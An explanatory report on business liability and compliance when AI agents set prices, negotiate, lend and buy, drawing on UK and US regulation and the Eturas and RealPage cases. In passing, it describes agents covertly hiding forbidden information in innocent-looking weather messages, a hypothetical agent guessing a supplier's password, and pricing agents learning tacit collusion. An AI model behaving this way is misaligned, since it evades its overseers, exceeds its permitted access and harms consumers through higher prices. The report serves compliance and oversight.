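# What businesses must know, test and monitor when AI agents make their economic decisions

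## Background: handing economic decisions to agents that cannot be fully explained

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, such as changing a price or placing an order, without needing approval for each step. Businesses use agents to help set prices, order stock, assess borrowers, negotiate with suppliers and make payments. They do so because software reacts to a market faster than staff can and costs less. But a business that delegates a decision to an agent often cannot say why the agent made it, and in many cases neither can the company that built the agent. Such a system is opaque, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot reliably tell why it produced a given output. UK regulators still hold the business responsible for legal compliance, so it needs a basis for relying on the agent other than a full explanation.

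AI products that help with a purchase or a price can be assistants or agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together, distinguishes the two in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). An assistant may look up live information and suggest a next step, while an agent uses that information in a repeated cycle of planning and acting, usually by operating other software, and keeps a memory of what it has done. An agent can be built on a large language model (the kind of system that produces text and powers chatbots), but the DRCF also counts older kinds of algorithm if they take in data, make decisions and carry out actions.

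The same paper sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An operator completes a limited workflow, such as submitting an expense claim, once a person has authorised it. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and described the top two levels as still largely theoretical. An operator can still do a lot of economic damage. For example, an agent that only changes prices has a narrow task, but nobody approves each change.

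### Which decisions businesses delegate

Pricing has the longest history. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing algorithms for decades, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) notes in *AI and collusion* (2026), and language models have since given many more businesses cheap access to predictive technology. Delta Air Lines, a well-known current case, uses technology from a company called Fetcherr to recommend fares in real time, according to *La IA de Delta amenaza el último chollo de los vuelos* (Muñoz-Gallego, 2026). Delta also wants constant machine-made decisions to replace slow human ones in pricing, upgrades, maintenance and other areas, according to *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (Leff, 2026). As long as an analyst approves each fare, the pricing system is not an agent in the sense above, though the distinction matters less if the analyst accepts nearly every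 recommendation.

Shops are moving in the same direction. US retailers and restaurant chains use AI tools to predict how customers will respond to a price (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*). Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, some of them on algorithmic pricing.

Negotiation offers a clearer example of full delegation. Walmart uses Pactum's agents at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts with its suppliers, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Pactum had earlier reported 2,000 simultaneous supplier negotiations and an average saving of 3%, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. On its website, Pactum lists more than 50 large companies as customers and counts over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell alone.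 All of these numbers come from the seller of the product, and a 3% saving is hard to interpret without knowing what human buyers would have got from the same suppliers.

In lending, agents mostly seem to work on the steps before the decision. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. At First Internet Bank of Indiana, agents cut the compliance review of a government-backed small-business loan from 8–10 hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). A person may still sign off on the loan, but now starts from a file that software prepared.

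Purchasing and payment are changing for both retailers and consumers. Retailers' own agents have begun to manage inventory and complete purchases, according to *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (PYMNTS, 2026). Walmart now allows outside shopping agents on its site under set terms (James, 2026, *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*). Consumers are more hesitant, and *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027* (Silberstein, 2026) reports a study in which only a small portion of them would be comfortable giving an agent full purchasing power in the near future.

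The best survey evidence on how far businesses have handed decisions to AI agents comes from finance. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the five most common uses of AI in the industry were back-office functions, led by process automation, which 79% of respondents had at least piloted. So although agents make real commercial decisions at large companies, most firms still use AI mainly for internal work.

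*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, gives some idea of what complete delegation could look like. In it, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and an agent that bought and sold personal belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and nobody could step in once trading had begun. The researchers also ran parallel versions of the market, randomly assigning participants a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one.

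The participants did not notice, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker one, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The participants were volunteers from a single company trading second-hand goods, so the exact numbers will not carry over to corporate procurement. But procurement probably shares the more general problem that someone who sees only their own agent's results has nothing to compare them with and can be content with a bad agent.

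### Who builds the agent and who uses it

A delegated decision usually involves at least two companies, and often three. The deployer uses the agent in its own operations. The vendor supplies the agent. The model developer trained the underlying model, and may also be the vendor. In the Delta case, Delta is the deployer and Fetcherr is the vendor. The DRCF refers to a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split between these companies. The law firm Burges Salmon says in *An eye on AI in financial services* that this split already causes friction between financial firms and their vendors.

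It is easy to assume that the model developer determines how the agent behaves, since it made the most complicated part. But a lot depends on how the others set the model up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) treats the set-up of a pricing agent as a separate object with six components:

- the price history that the model sees
- the prices it may choose from
- the form in which it must answer
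- how often it may act
- the notes it carries over from one decision to the next
- the prompt (its written instructions) and related settings

In one configuration in that study, the model sets one price per period after reading the raw history of the last 100 periods and a notepad that it rewrites at every decision. The vendor chooses some of these components and the deployer chooses others. Unlike the model's inner workings, all six can be written down, so a deployer that does not know them is missing information that somebody has.

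### Three sources of opacity

The most familiar obstacle to explaining an agent's decision is the model's computation. A language model produces its output through arithmetic on billions of numbers that were adjusted automatically during training. No programmer wrote a rule such as "match the rival's price when stock is high", so there is no such rule to look up. The model can write a justification for its price, but that justification is also an output and may not match the computation that produced the price.

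The second source is commercial secrecy. Vendors may keep their design, their instructions to the model and their data sources to themselves. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that 75% already used AI and that about a third of the uses came from third parties. Nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it (Finextra, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*). The survey predates most of today's agents. In a statement on the UK launch of Meta's personal agent Muse, the CMA (2026) warned that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how the product works. The CMA was writing about consumers, but a retailer that buys in a pricing agent is in much the same position.

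Secrecy about a tool's data can be more serious than secrecy about its design. According to *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, by the law firm TLT, the CMA opened an investigation in March 2026 into the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott and into CoStar, which operates a tool that all three used. The CMA suspects that the hotels used the tool to share competitively sensitive information, which is non-public information about a rival that reduces uncertainty about how it will compete. If it is right, the key fact is where the data came from, and no hotel could have learned that by studying the tool's mathematics.

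The third source of opacity lies outside the agent. The effect of a price depends on how rivals respond, and if rivals use agents too, each agent is reacting to the others. The DRCF warns that harmful behaviour can arise across a network of agents even if each one looks harmless by itself. A side experiment in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) shows one way this could happen. Four copies of a small language model set prices in two separate two-firm markets. When the model always gave its most likely answer, all four copies played identically, and the researchers had to add randomness before the experiment could go ahead. Real businesses would give their agents different data and instructions, so they should expect less uniformity, but two rivals that buy the same model may still find their prices moving together without any contact between them. Conversely, research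 that the CMA cites found that a larger and more varied set of agents can reduce the risk of collusion.

Interpretability methods, which explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, could in principle solve the first of these problems. They would help much less with secrecy, because they require access to the model's internals, which the vendor or model developer may refuse. Even full access would not reveal whether a number fed into the model came from a rival's confidential records. The remedy for secrecy is contracts and disclosure. Interpretability would also not remove the uncertainty about other agents. A complete explanation of one agent would show how it responds to every possible price from a rival, but the market outcome also depends on how the rival's agent responds. To learn about that, a deployer has to test its agent against simulated rivals and monitor real prices.

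No method completely explains an agent's decisions, so deployers have to rely on procedures, for which there are three main sets of expectations. Antitrust compliance programs are a company's internal rules, training and checks for preventing and detecting breaches of competition law, and these programs increasingly need to cover pricing software. In model risk guidance, banking supervisors ask banks to check, challenge and monitor the models they rely on, because a decision based on a wrong or misused model can cause financial harm. Guidance on AI agents is the newest, and mostly explains how existing duties, such as those in consumer law, apply when software acts on a company's behalf.

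### Competitive prices and tacit collusion

Much of the concern about pricing agents involves a few terms from economics, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. Each kettle costs a shop $20, including a normal return on investment. Every day, 100 customers each buy one kettle from the cheaper shop, splitting evenly if the prices are equal, and no customer will pay more than $30.

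If both shops charge $30, each sells 50 kettles and earns $500 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $29 wins all 100 customers and earns $900, until the other shop cuts its price too. As long as each shop keeps trying to take the other's customers, the price falls towards $20. This is the competitive price, the level to which rivalry between sellers pushes prices. A price held above it is supracompetitive.

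Now suppose each shop has learned that any cut sets off a price war that starts the next day and ends at $21, where each shop earns $50 a day. A shop that cuts its price earns $400 more on the first day and $450 less on every later day, so both shops stay at $30. This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement because each expects the others to punish a cut. Algorithmic collusion is a broader term for prices held above that level through the use or interaction of pricing algorithms, with or without an agreement between people. Language-model agents have reached such prices in simulated markets.

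If kettles cost the shops $29 each, a price of $30 would be close to the competitive price, so a $30 price alone does not prove collusion. If the price is too high, two managers may have agreed on it, two agents may have arrived at it independently, or a shared vendor may have steered both shops to it. Telling these cases apart requires information about costs, the agents' data and instructions, and what happens when one shop cuts its price.

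### A running example: the online retailer

A hypothetical online retailer sells 5,000 products and has two main rivals. It bought a pricing agent from a vendor, which built the agent on a language model that another company trained. The agent makes 20,000 price changes a day, an average of four per product, or about one every four seconds. If 1% of the changes were mistakes, the retailer would post 200 wrong prices a day.

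The retailer can see each price its agent sets, its own sales at that price and its rivals' public prices, but not the inside of the model. It relies on the vendor to say which data the agent uses, and it does not know whether either rival has bought the same agent.

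## Working out what the business will be held responsible for

A business that cannot explain its agent's decision can still be liable for it. Some legal rules apply whatever anyone at the business knew, while others require proof of carelessness, intent or an agreement with a rival. The online retailer could face claims under all of these rules over a single agent.

### What the deployer's knowledge changes

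Consumer law is the strictest. Suppose the retailer's agent advertises a kettle as reduced from $40 to $30 when the shop never charged $40. The retailer has misled its customers even if no employee saw the advertisement, because the law attributes the agent's act to the business. UK and US authorities don't have to prove in a civil case that anyone meant to deceive. Whether the retailer knows about the problem mainly affects how long it lasts. If 1% of the agent's 20,000 daily price changes include a false discount, the retailer is responsible for 1,400 misleading prices if it notices after a week and 73,000 if it notices after a year.

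Negligence depends on whether the business took reasonable care. Suppose a purchasing agent orders phone chargers from a supplier whose safety certificate has expired, and one of them catches fire. Apart from any claim about the charger itself, the injured customer could argue that the retailer should have tested the agent or limited the suppliers it could use. The business must take more care over a risk it knows about than over one that nobody could have foreseen. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that practices that count as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards are more settled, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

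The law treats a business as knowing what a reasonable business in its place would have found out, which is called constructive knowledge. The CMA applies this idea to pricing tools, saying that a business may be breaking competition law if it can "reasonably expect" that a recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. If a vendor advertises insight into rivals' future promotions, its customers would have trouble claiming that they had no reason to question the source. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in VM Remonts (2016), where an outside contractor had helped several companies with their bids for the same contract. It held that a company can be liable for such a contractor's collusion if the company could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

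Offences that need intent are much harder to apply to agents. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Suppose a retailer's AI purchasing agent, told only to find the lowest price, guesses a password and reads a supplier's quotes to other customers. A human buyer who did this would probably be committing a crime, but nobody at the retailer meant it to happen. Law professor Paul Ohm described this gap to a US Senate subcommittee, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable under current law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The deployer's knowledge could matter a great deal, because a manager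 who learns about the password guessing and lets it continue may supply the missing intent.

The gap is narrower when a company designs its agent to take the disputed action. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. According to PYMNTS, the court found that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the users'. The case has gone to appeal. A retailer whose purchasing agent logs into suppliers' websites should therefore check that the suppliers allow it.

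### What regulators have said about responsibility

UK regulators apply existing law to AI agents, which leaves deployers little room to blame the software. In October 2026 the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom published a joint DRCF statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It covers how current law applies to consumers' personal AI agents, so it is relevant to a retailer's pricing agent only by analogy.

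The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) is closer to the retailer's situation. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's acts just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The law firm Cooley (2026) takes the guiding principle to be that a business owes consumers no less when it uses an agent in place of a person. A business that doesn't check whether its vendor trained the agent properly may break the law, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law it explains is.

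At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to companies describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way to avoid liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This argument is convincing when the agent does what the business told it to do, but less helpful when a retailer asks for higher profits and the agent finds a way to get them that nobody at the retailer chose.

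Ferguson also remarked that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that this creates a de facto federal standard requiring businesses to keep unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits applied. One remark seems weak support for that conclusion, especially as Ferguson had told a Senate committee in April that the FTC should not become a general AI regulator (Hughes (2026), *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). Even so, a retailer without such logs would struggle to show what it had told its agent to do.

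California has gone further by passing a law, AB 316. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm. A deployer can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

### How far an agent resembles an employee

The CMA's comparison works well for ordinary commercial mistakes. A retailer chooses to use an agent, decides what it may do and keeps the profit, just as it would with a pricing manager. Customers can't tell whether the agent or the manager set a price, and they can't supervise either. If businesses could avoid liability by delegating to software, they would have a reason to delegate the decisions most likely to break the law.

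The comparison with an employee fails when liability depends on a state of mind. A company has no mind, so courts look at what its people knew and intended. If an employee secretly agrees prices with a rival, a court can attribute that intention to the company, even if senior management knew nothing. An AI agent has no intention that the law recognises. It also has no separate legal personality, as the law firm Bristows points out, so it is unclear whether it is an "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts for another.

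The threat of being caught and punished doesn't deter software as it does a manager. A manager who fixes prices risks dismissal, disqualification as a director or a criminal conviction, and the CMA pays up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels. The retailer can instead rewrite the agent's instructions, which corrects its behaviour across all 5,000 products at once. But a vendor can also replace the underlying model overnight, leaving the retailer with one it has never assessed.

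The comparison is most misleading when the vendor also serves the retailer's rivals. Few shops would hire a pricing manager who already sets prices for a competitor, but businesses often buy the same software as their competitors. The danger depends on what the agents share. Two agents that use the same model but separate data may set similar prices, but neither has access to the other shop's plans. If the vendor pools its clients' confidential data, each agent may use the other shop's plans to set prices, much as a manager employed by both shops could.

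### Why collusion is the hard case

Most competition law on collusion concerns coordination between businesses. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a claimant must prove an agreement. EU law (Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) and UK law (the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998) also cover concerted practices, a looser form of coordination in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing.

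Agents may be able to produce the effects of a cartel without either. In the kettle example, two shops that charge $30 instead of $20 cost their 100 customers $1,000 a day in total. The customers lose the same amount however the shops arrived at $30, but the legal position varies. The CMA uses four scenarios from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, which would look like this for the two shops:

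- **The managers agree on $30 and use software to stick to it.** This is plainly illegal. The CMA fined the poster seller Trod £163,371 after it agreed with a rival, GB eye, not to undercut each other on Amazon, according to Bristows.
- **A shared vendor uses each shop's confidential information to guide the other's price.** This can be illegal even if the shops never communicate directly, because UK law covers information that passes through a third party.
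- **Each shop's software predictably follows price rises and punishes cuts.** The Chapter I prohibition applies only if this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.
- **Agents with instructions to maximise profit learn to hold the price at $30.** Unless the shops have also communicated in some way, it is hard to see what the agreement or concerted practice would be.

It makes sense to require more than a high price, because shops have to be allowed to look at each other's prices and respond, which is also how competition works. A court that banned tacit collusion between human managers would have to tell them what to ignore when they set a price. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that algorithms change this, because the law could prohibit certain pricing algorithms and investigators could examine or test them, which they can't do with a manager's mind. His proposal is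 attractive, but the part that relies on reading the code works less well for language models.

Even when pricing is lawful, the CMA can use a market investigation to remedy harmful coordination without having to show that the businesses reached any understanding.

Responsibility is harder to determine when agents communicate with each other. In research cited by the CMA, AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. If employees of two rival companies did this, courts would attribute the exchange to the companies. Treating agents like employees would lead to the same result, but it is unclear whether courts will do that when no human knew about the contact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks UK regulators are already concerned about collusion between agents "even absent explicit agreement between the humans behind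 those systems".

### Eturas and the message in the mailbox

The most useful precedent on what a business should know about shared software involved an ordinary booking system that Eturas, a Lithuanian company, licensed to travel agencies for selling holidays on their own websites. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the facts from the judgment. On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas emailed at least one agency, asking it to vote on whether to cut the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%.

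Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator announced through the internal mailbox that from 2 pm the system would automatically reduce any discount above 3% to 3%. Agencies could still give customers larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority concluded that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in an anticompetitive practice, and fined them a total of 5 million litas, then the national currency.

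Some agencies replied that they had never received or read the message, because the system accounted for very little of their turnover. The authority argued that a business can't ignore messages about the tools it uses. A Lithuanian court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could presume that the agencies knew, or should have known, about the cap.

In *Eturas and Others v Lietuvos Respublikos konkurencijos taryba* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that awareness was crucial. If an agency knew about the message and the cap then took effect, a court may presume that the agency joined a concerted practice, even if it said nothing. The law firm A&L Goodbody explains in *Competition Law in the Online Environment* that the Court relied on earlier cases about companies that sat through cartel meetings without objecting.

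An agency could rebut this presumption by showing that it had publicly distanced itself from the cap or reported it to the authorities. It could also use other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving discounts above 3%.

An agency's awareness of the message still has to be proved. The Court held that, because of the presumption of innocence, a judge can't decide that the agency ought to have known about the message merely because the administrator sent it. But the judge can infer awareness from the sending together with other consistent evidence. The agency can then respond that it never received the message or didn't look at that part of the system (also covered in Informa Connect's account of the case).

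For the online retailer, the equivalent might be a release note announcing that the vendor's agent will no longer let any client price below a "market floor". A manager who reads the note and does nothing is in a weak position. A manager who objects, reports the floor and makes the agent keep undercutting it has evidence that the retailer acted independently. Eturas is much less help to a claimant if two agents learn to avoid price cuts by themselves, because there is no announcement. The case also doesn't settle whether a business is aware of a message that only its AI agent has opened.

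### Whether looking creates liability

Eturas seems to favour agencies that did not open their mail, which supports an argument against monitoring. Suppose the retailer audits its agent and finds that the agent has stopped undercutting a rival and now follows each of the rival's price rises within minutes. A regulator or a claimant's lawyers may be able to obtain the audit report. If the retailer keeps using the agent, the report is evidence that the retailer knew what the agent was doing. A competitor that never ran an audit has no such report, so a cautious lawyer might advise the retailer not to run one either.

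I expect this argument to appeal most to businesses that share a vendor, since awareness matters most there. It doesn't work in consumer law, which attributes the agent's acts to the retailer whether or not anyone checked. Constructive knowledge weakens it considerably in competition law, because not checking doesn't protect a retailer that could reasonably expect its vendor to be using rivals' confidential data.

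Deliberate ignorance can also count as knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acting to avoid learning it. An email in which a manager cancels an audit because of what it might find would be good evidence of both. But the doctrine doesn't cover a retailer that never thought about the risk, so businesses that have seen no warning signs still have some incentive not to look.

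But finding out early lets the retailer stop the conduct, gather evidence of its independence and possibly receive credit for its compliance program. It can also apply for leniency, which the CMA has extended to exchanges of competitively sensitive information through a shared algorithm. In Eturas, the agency that reported the cap received immunity from fines.

Knowing about a high price also doesn't amount to agreeing on it with a rival. If an audit shows that two agents reached $30 without any communication, the law probably permits that price. The report might embarrass the retailer in court, but it wouldn't show that the retailer had contact with the rival.

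The serious risk is finding a problem and not acting on it. The CMA warns that businesses may break consumer law if they fail to act quickly on an agent's errors. So before the retailer starts monitoring, it should decide who will read the results and give that person the power to change or stop the agent.

### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

Deployers can reasonably object to being held responsible for faults in a model they cannot inspect. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. The economic case for this is fairly strong, because a model developer knows more about the model than its customers do and can fix a fault once for all of them, while thousands of deployers would each have to discover it separately. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini,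 2026) argues that the current gaps in liability are especially large for model developers.

Stanciuc reports that members of Congress have proposed two ways to fill these gaps. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it did not reasonably restrict its model's ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under this strict liability, claimants would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult, but developers would have to pay for harms they had no practical way to prevent.

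Ferguson made the opposing case before he became FTC chair. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that punishing a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers and would discourage innovation. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. The agency still pursues companies that make false claims about what their AI products can do, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It could therefore act against a vendor that falsely advertises a pricing agent as unable to collude.

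Pricing strengthens the opposing case somewhat. The deployer chooses the market, the goal and many of the agent's settings, and the same model could price competitively in one set-up and keep prices high in another. The model developer usually won't see either market. It seems fairest for liability to follow control, so that the developer answers for faults it knew about and hid, the vendor for the data it pools, and the deployer for its instructions and its response to warning signs. This will be hard to apply to chains of agents from different companies. The DRCF, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, expects that cascading errors and opaque interactions between agents may make responsibility harder to establish.

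Existing law already applies to some vendors. The CMA warns that a pricing service could be liable if it bases recommendations to rival businesses on confidential information from each of them. In AC Treuhand (2015), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that an intermediary can be liable for facilitating anticompetitive practices. A platform that wrote the restrictive terms could hardly claim not to know about them (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017). In a US discrimination case, a court let claims proceed against Workday on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable, but it exposed the company to a direct claim alongside its customers.

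The retailer can also negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover certain losses. This may recover some of its losses, but Frankfurt Kurnit notes that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. *When AI Acts*, from the legal publisher SCL, similarly concludes that under the CMA's guidance, a deployer that shifts the financial risk to its vendor still has to answer to the regulator.

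## Running an antitrust compliance program that covers pricing agents

An antitrust compliance program should prevent violations, or at least find them before a regulator does, whereas an indemnity helps only after somebody has found a problem. Companies developed these programs to catch managers who talk to competitors, so a business with a pricing agent has to extend its program to software.

### What a program is worth in an investigation

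In the US, even a good compliance program is not a defence if a company's managers fixed prices. But under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024), prosecutors consider the program when they decide whether to bring charges and what sentence to recommend. They look at the program as it stood at the time of the offence and at any later improvements. The guidance mainly covers crimes such as price fixing and bid rigging, but the Department's civil lawyers weigh many of the same factors when a company wants to settle without an outside monitor.

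At sentencing, an effective program takes three points off the company's culpability score, which courts use to calculate fines. A drop from 8 to 5, for example, cuts the fine by more than a third, because the court multiplies the base fine by between 1 and 2 instead of between 1.6 and 3.2.

A company loses this credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence to the government. Its program is also presumed ineffective if certain senior people took part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it. That group includes anyone with the authority to set prices, so at the online retailer it would probably include the manager who configures the pricing agent. To rebut the presumption, the retailer would have to show, among other things, that its program found the offence before outsiders did or were likely to.

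Finding a violation early can do more than reduce a fine, because the first company to report a cartel and cooperate can avoid prosecution altogether. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads the Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, said companies are also racing their own employees and other insiders, who can now earn a reward if they report before the company does. The Department announced the first reward, of $1 million, in January 2026. Glad pointed out that engineers, data scientists and account managers may all be able to see an arrangement that runs through software. In September he urged companies to ask for a leniency marker, which holds their place in the queue, before they finish investigating, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

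### The Justice Department's questions

Prosecutors first ask whether the program addresses and prohibits criminal antitrust violations, whether it detected the violation and helped the company report it promptly, and to what extent senior management was involved. They then consider nine factors, some of which include questions about technology.

| Factor | Questions that bear on AI or pricing software |
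|---|---|
| Design and comprehensiveness | Does the company update the program for new technology and emerging risks? |
| Culture of compliance | None specific to technology |
| Responsibility and resources | Does compliance have technology comparable to that of other functions? |
| Risk assessment | Does the company assess and reduce the antitrust risk of its AI and revenue management software? Do compliance staff take part in deployment and understand the tools? How quickly can the company detect and correct bad decisions? |
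| Training and communication | Does training cover permitted and prohibited uses of AI? |
| Monitoring and auditing | Do compliance staff monitor decisions made by AI? Can they get the relevant data promptly? |
| Confidential reporting | None specific to technology |
| Incentives and discipline | None specific to technology |
| Remediation | None specific to technology |

The Department does not treat the factors as a checklist, and it expects less formality from a small company than from a large one. The guidance has no legal force. But a company that has never considered these questions will struggle to answer them during an investigation.

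The questions on risk assessment would change the retailer's routine the most, because the company has to involve compliance staff when it deploys a tool such as the pricing agent. It would be sensible to involve them again whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model.

Glad's September remarks suggest a practical test of whether a company understands its pricing tool: it should know what data go into the tool, where the outputs go and whether anyone pools competitors' non-public information or feeds it back into prices. Somebody at the vendor should be able to write these facts down. Understanding the tool can't require explaining every price, because often nobody can. Glad has also criticised companies whose AI governance covers privacy, cybersecurity and bias but not whether a tool helps competitors coordinate, and he doesn't accept "We just follow the model" as a control.

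The question about speed is hard to answer well when an agent makes 20,000 price changes a day. If compliance staff review its behaviour once a month, a fault that starts just after one review could affect 600,000 changes before the next. A daily automated check reduces that to 20,000, if someone can act on the result the same day. If the detailed price history is on the vendor's servers, the retailer should secure access to it in the contract, because prosecutors ask whether compliance staff can get all relevant data promptly.

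The guidance defines AI broadly to include systems with and without human oversight. The definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a program that always undercuts the cheapest rival by one cent. But the Department also asks about "algorithmic revenue management software" and other new technology, so the retailer gains little by arguing that its tool is too simple to be AI.

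The Department issued this version in November 2024, shortly before a change of administration, and lawyers wondered whether the new leadership would keep it (DLA Piper, 2026). It appears to have done so. Glad told companies in May 2026 to read the AI questions in full, and his September remarks followed the same lines. The guidance's basic structure of three questions and nine factors dates from the first Trump administration, according to *Antitrust Division Updates Its Corporate Compliance Guidance for Criminal Investigations* (Fredricks, Sheerin and York, 2025).

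Guidance on the underlying law may change sooner. In February 2026 the Department and the FTC asked for comments on possible new guidance about collaboration between competitors, including algorithmic pricing and data sharing (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

### The CMA's steps for businesses

The CMA gives more direct advice about the software. It suggests steps that businesses "may consider" in its post of 4 March 2026, and says that the risk depends on the market, the tool's design and how people use it. Some steps are ordinary compliance work, such as training staff in how competition law applies to algorithms, but others require information that only the vendor has.

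| Step | What the retailer can do alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its own confidential data from rivals | Limit what it uploads | A record of where the data go |
| Keep rivals' confidential data out of its prices | Check the data feeds it supplies | The sources of all other data, including training data |
| Take care with an algorithm that a rival also uses | Read the vendor's marketing, and keep staff from discussing the tool with rivals | Whether rivals are customers, and what the clients share |
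| Audit input data and statistical methods | Audit its own inputs | Documents or access covering the rest |
| Stress-test the prompts | Design the tests | A copy of the agent to test |
| Add anti-collusion instructions | Draft them | The ability to read and change the prompt |
| Report concerns and consider leniency | Do all of it | Nothing |

Most of these steps require information about the vendor's data sources, prompt and other customers, but none requires anyone to interpret the language model's internal computations. A vendor could provide this information without knowing why the model chose a particular price. So a vendor that replies that its model is too complex to explain hasn't answered the question about data.

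The step about rivals' data is the hardest to complete without the vendor's help. If the agent raises the price of a kettle a day before a rival does, it may have used the rival's confidential plans, or it may have predicted the rise from public stock levels. The retailer can't tell which happened from its own prices, so it needs the vendor's records. The CMA's standard of what a business can "reasonably expect" gives the retailer a reason to insist on them.

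The CMA warns that a traditional algorithm audit may not be enough for an agent built on a language model. It suggests "linguistic stress testing", which means changing the wording of the agent's instructions to see whether its behaviour changes. The reason is that researchers have found that language-model pricing agents in simulated markets are sensitive to their prompts. For example, an instruction to protect long-term profit might make an agent more reluctant to start a price war than an instruction to increase sales, even though a manager could see both as harmless.

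The CMA also suggests explicit anti-collusion constraints. The retailer might instruct its agent not to communicate with competitors or signal future prices, and to ignore any confidential information it comes across. These instructions are easy to add and would be useful evidence of the retailer's intent, but they are weak evidence of what the agent does. This is especially true since agents in experiments have covertly shared information they were instructed not to share. A limit enforced by separate software, such as one that blocks all messages to rivals, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

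### What the rental cases require

The most detailed description of an acceptable pricing tool comes from the US case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it non-public data, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

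The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes the data software uses to generate a price from the data its developer used to train it. RealPage must stop using other owners' non-public data to generate rents, with a narrow exception for properties without enough history. It may still train models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. It may use the rent data to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. Models trained on this data can't identify geographic effects below the state level.

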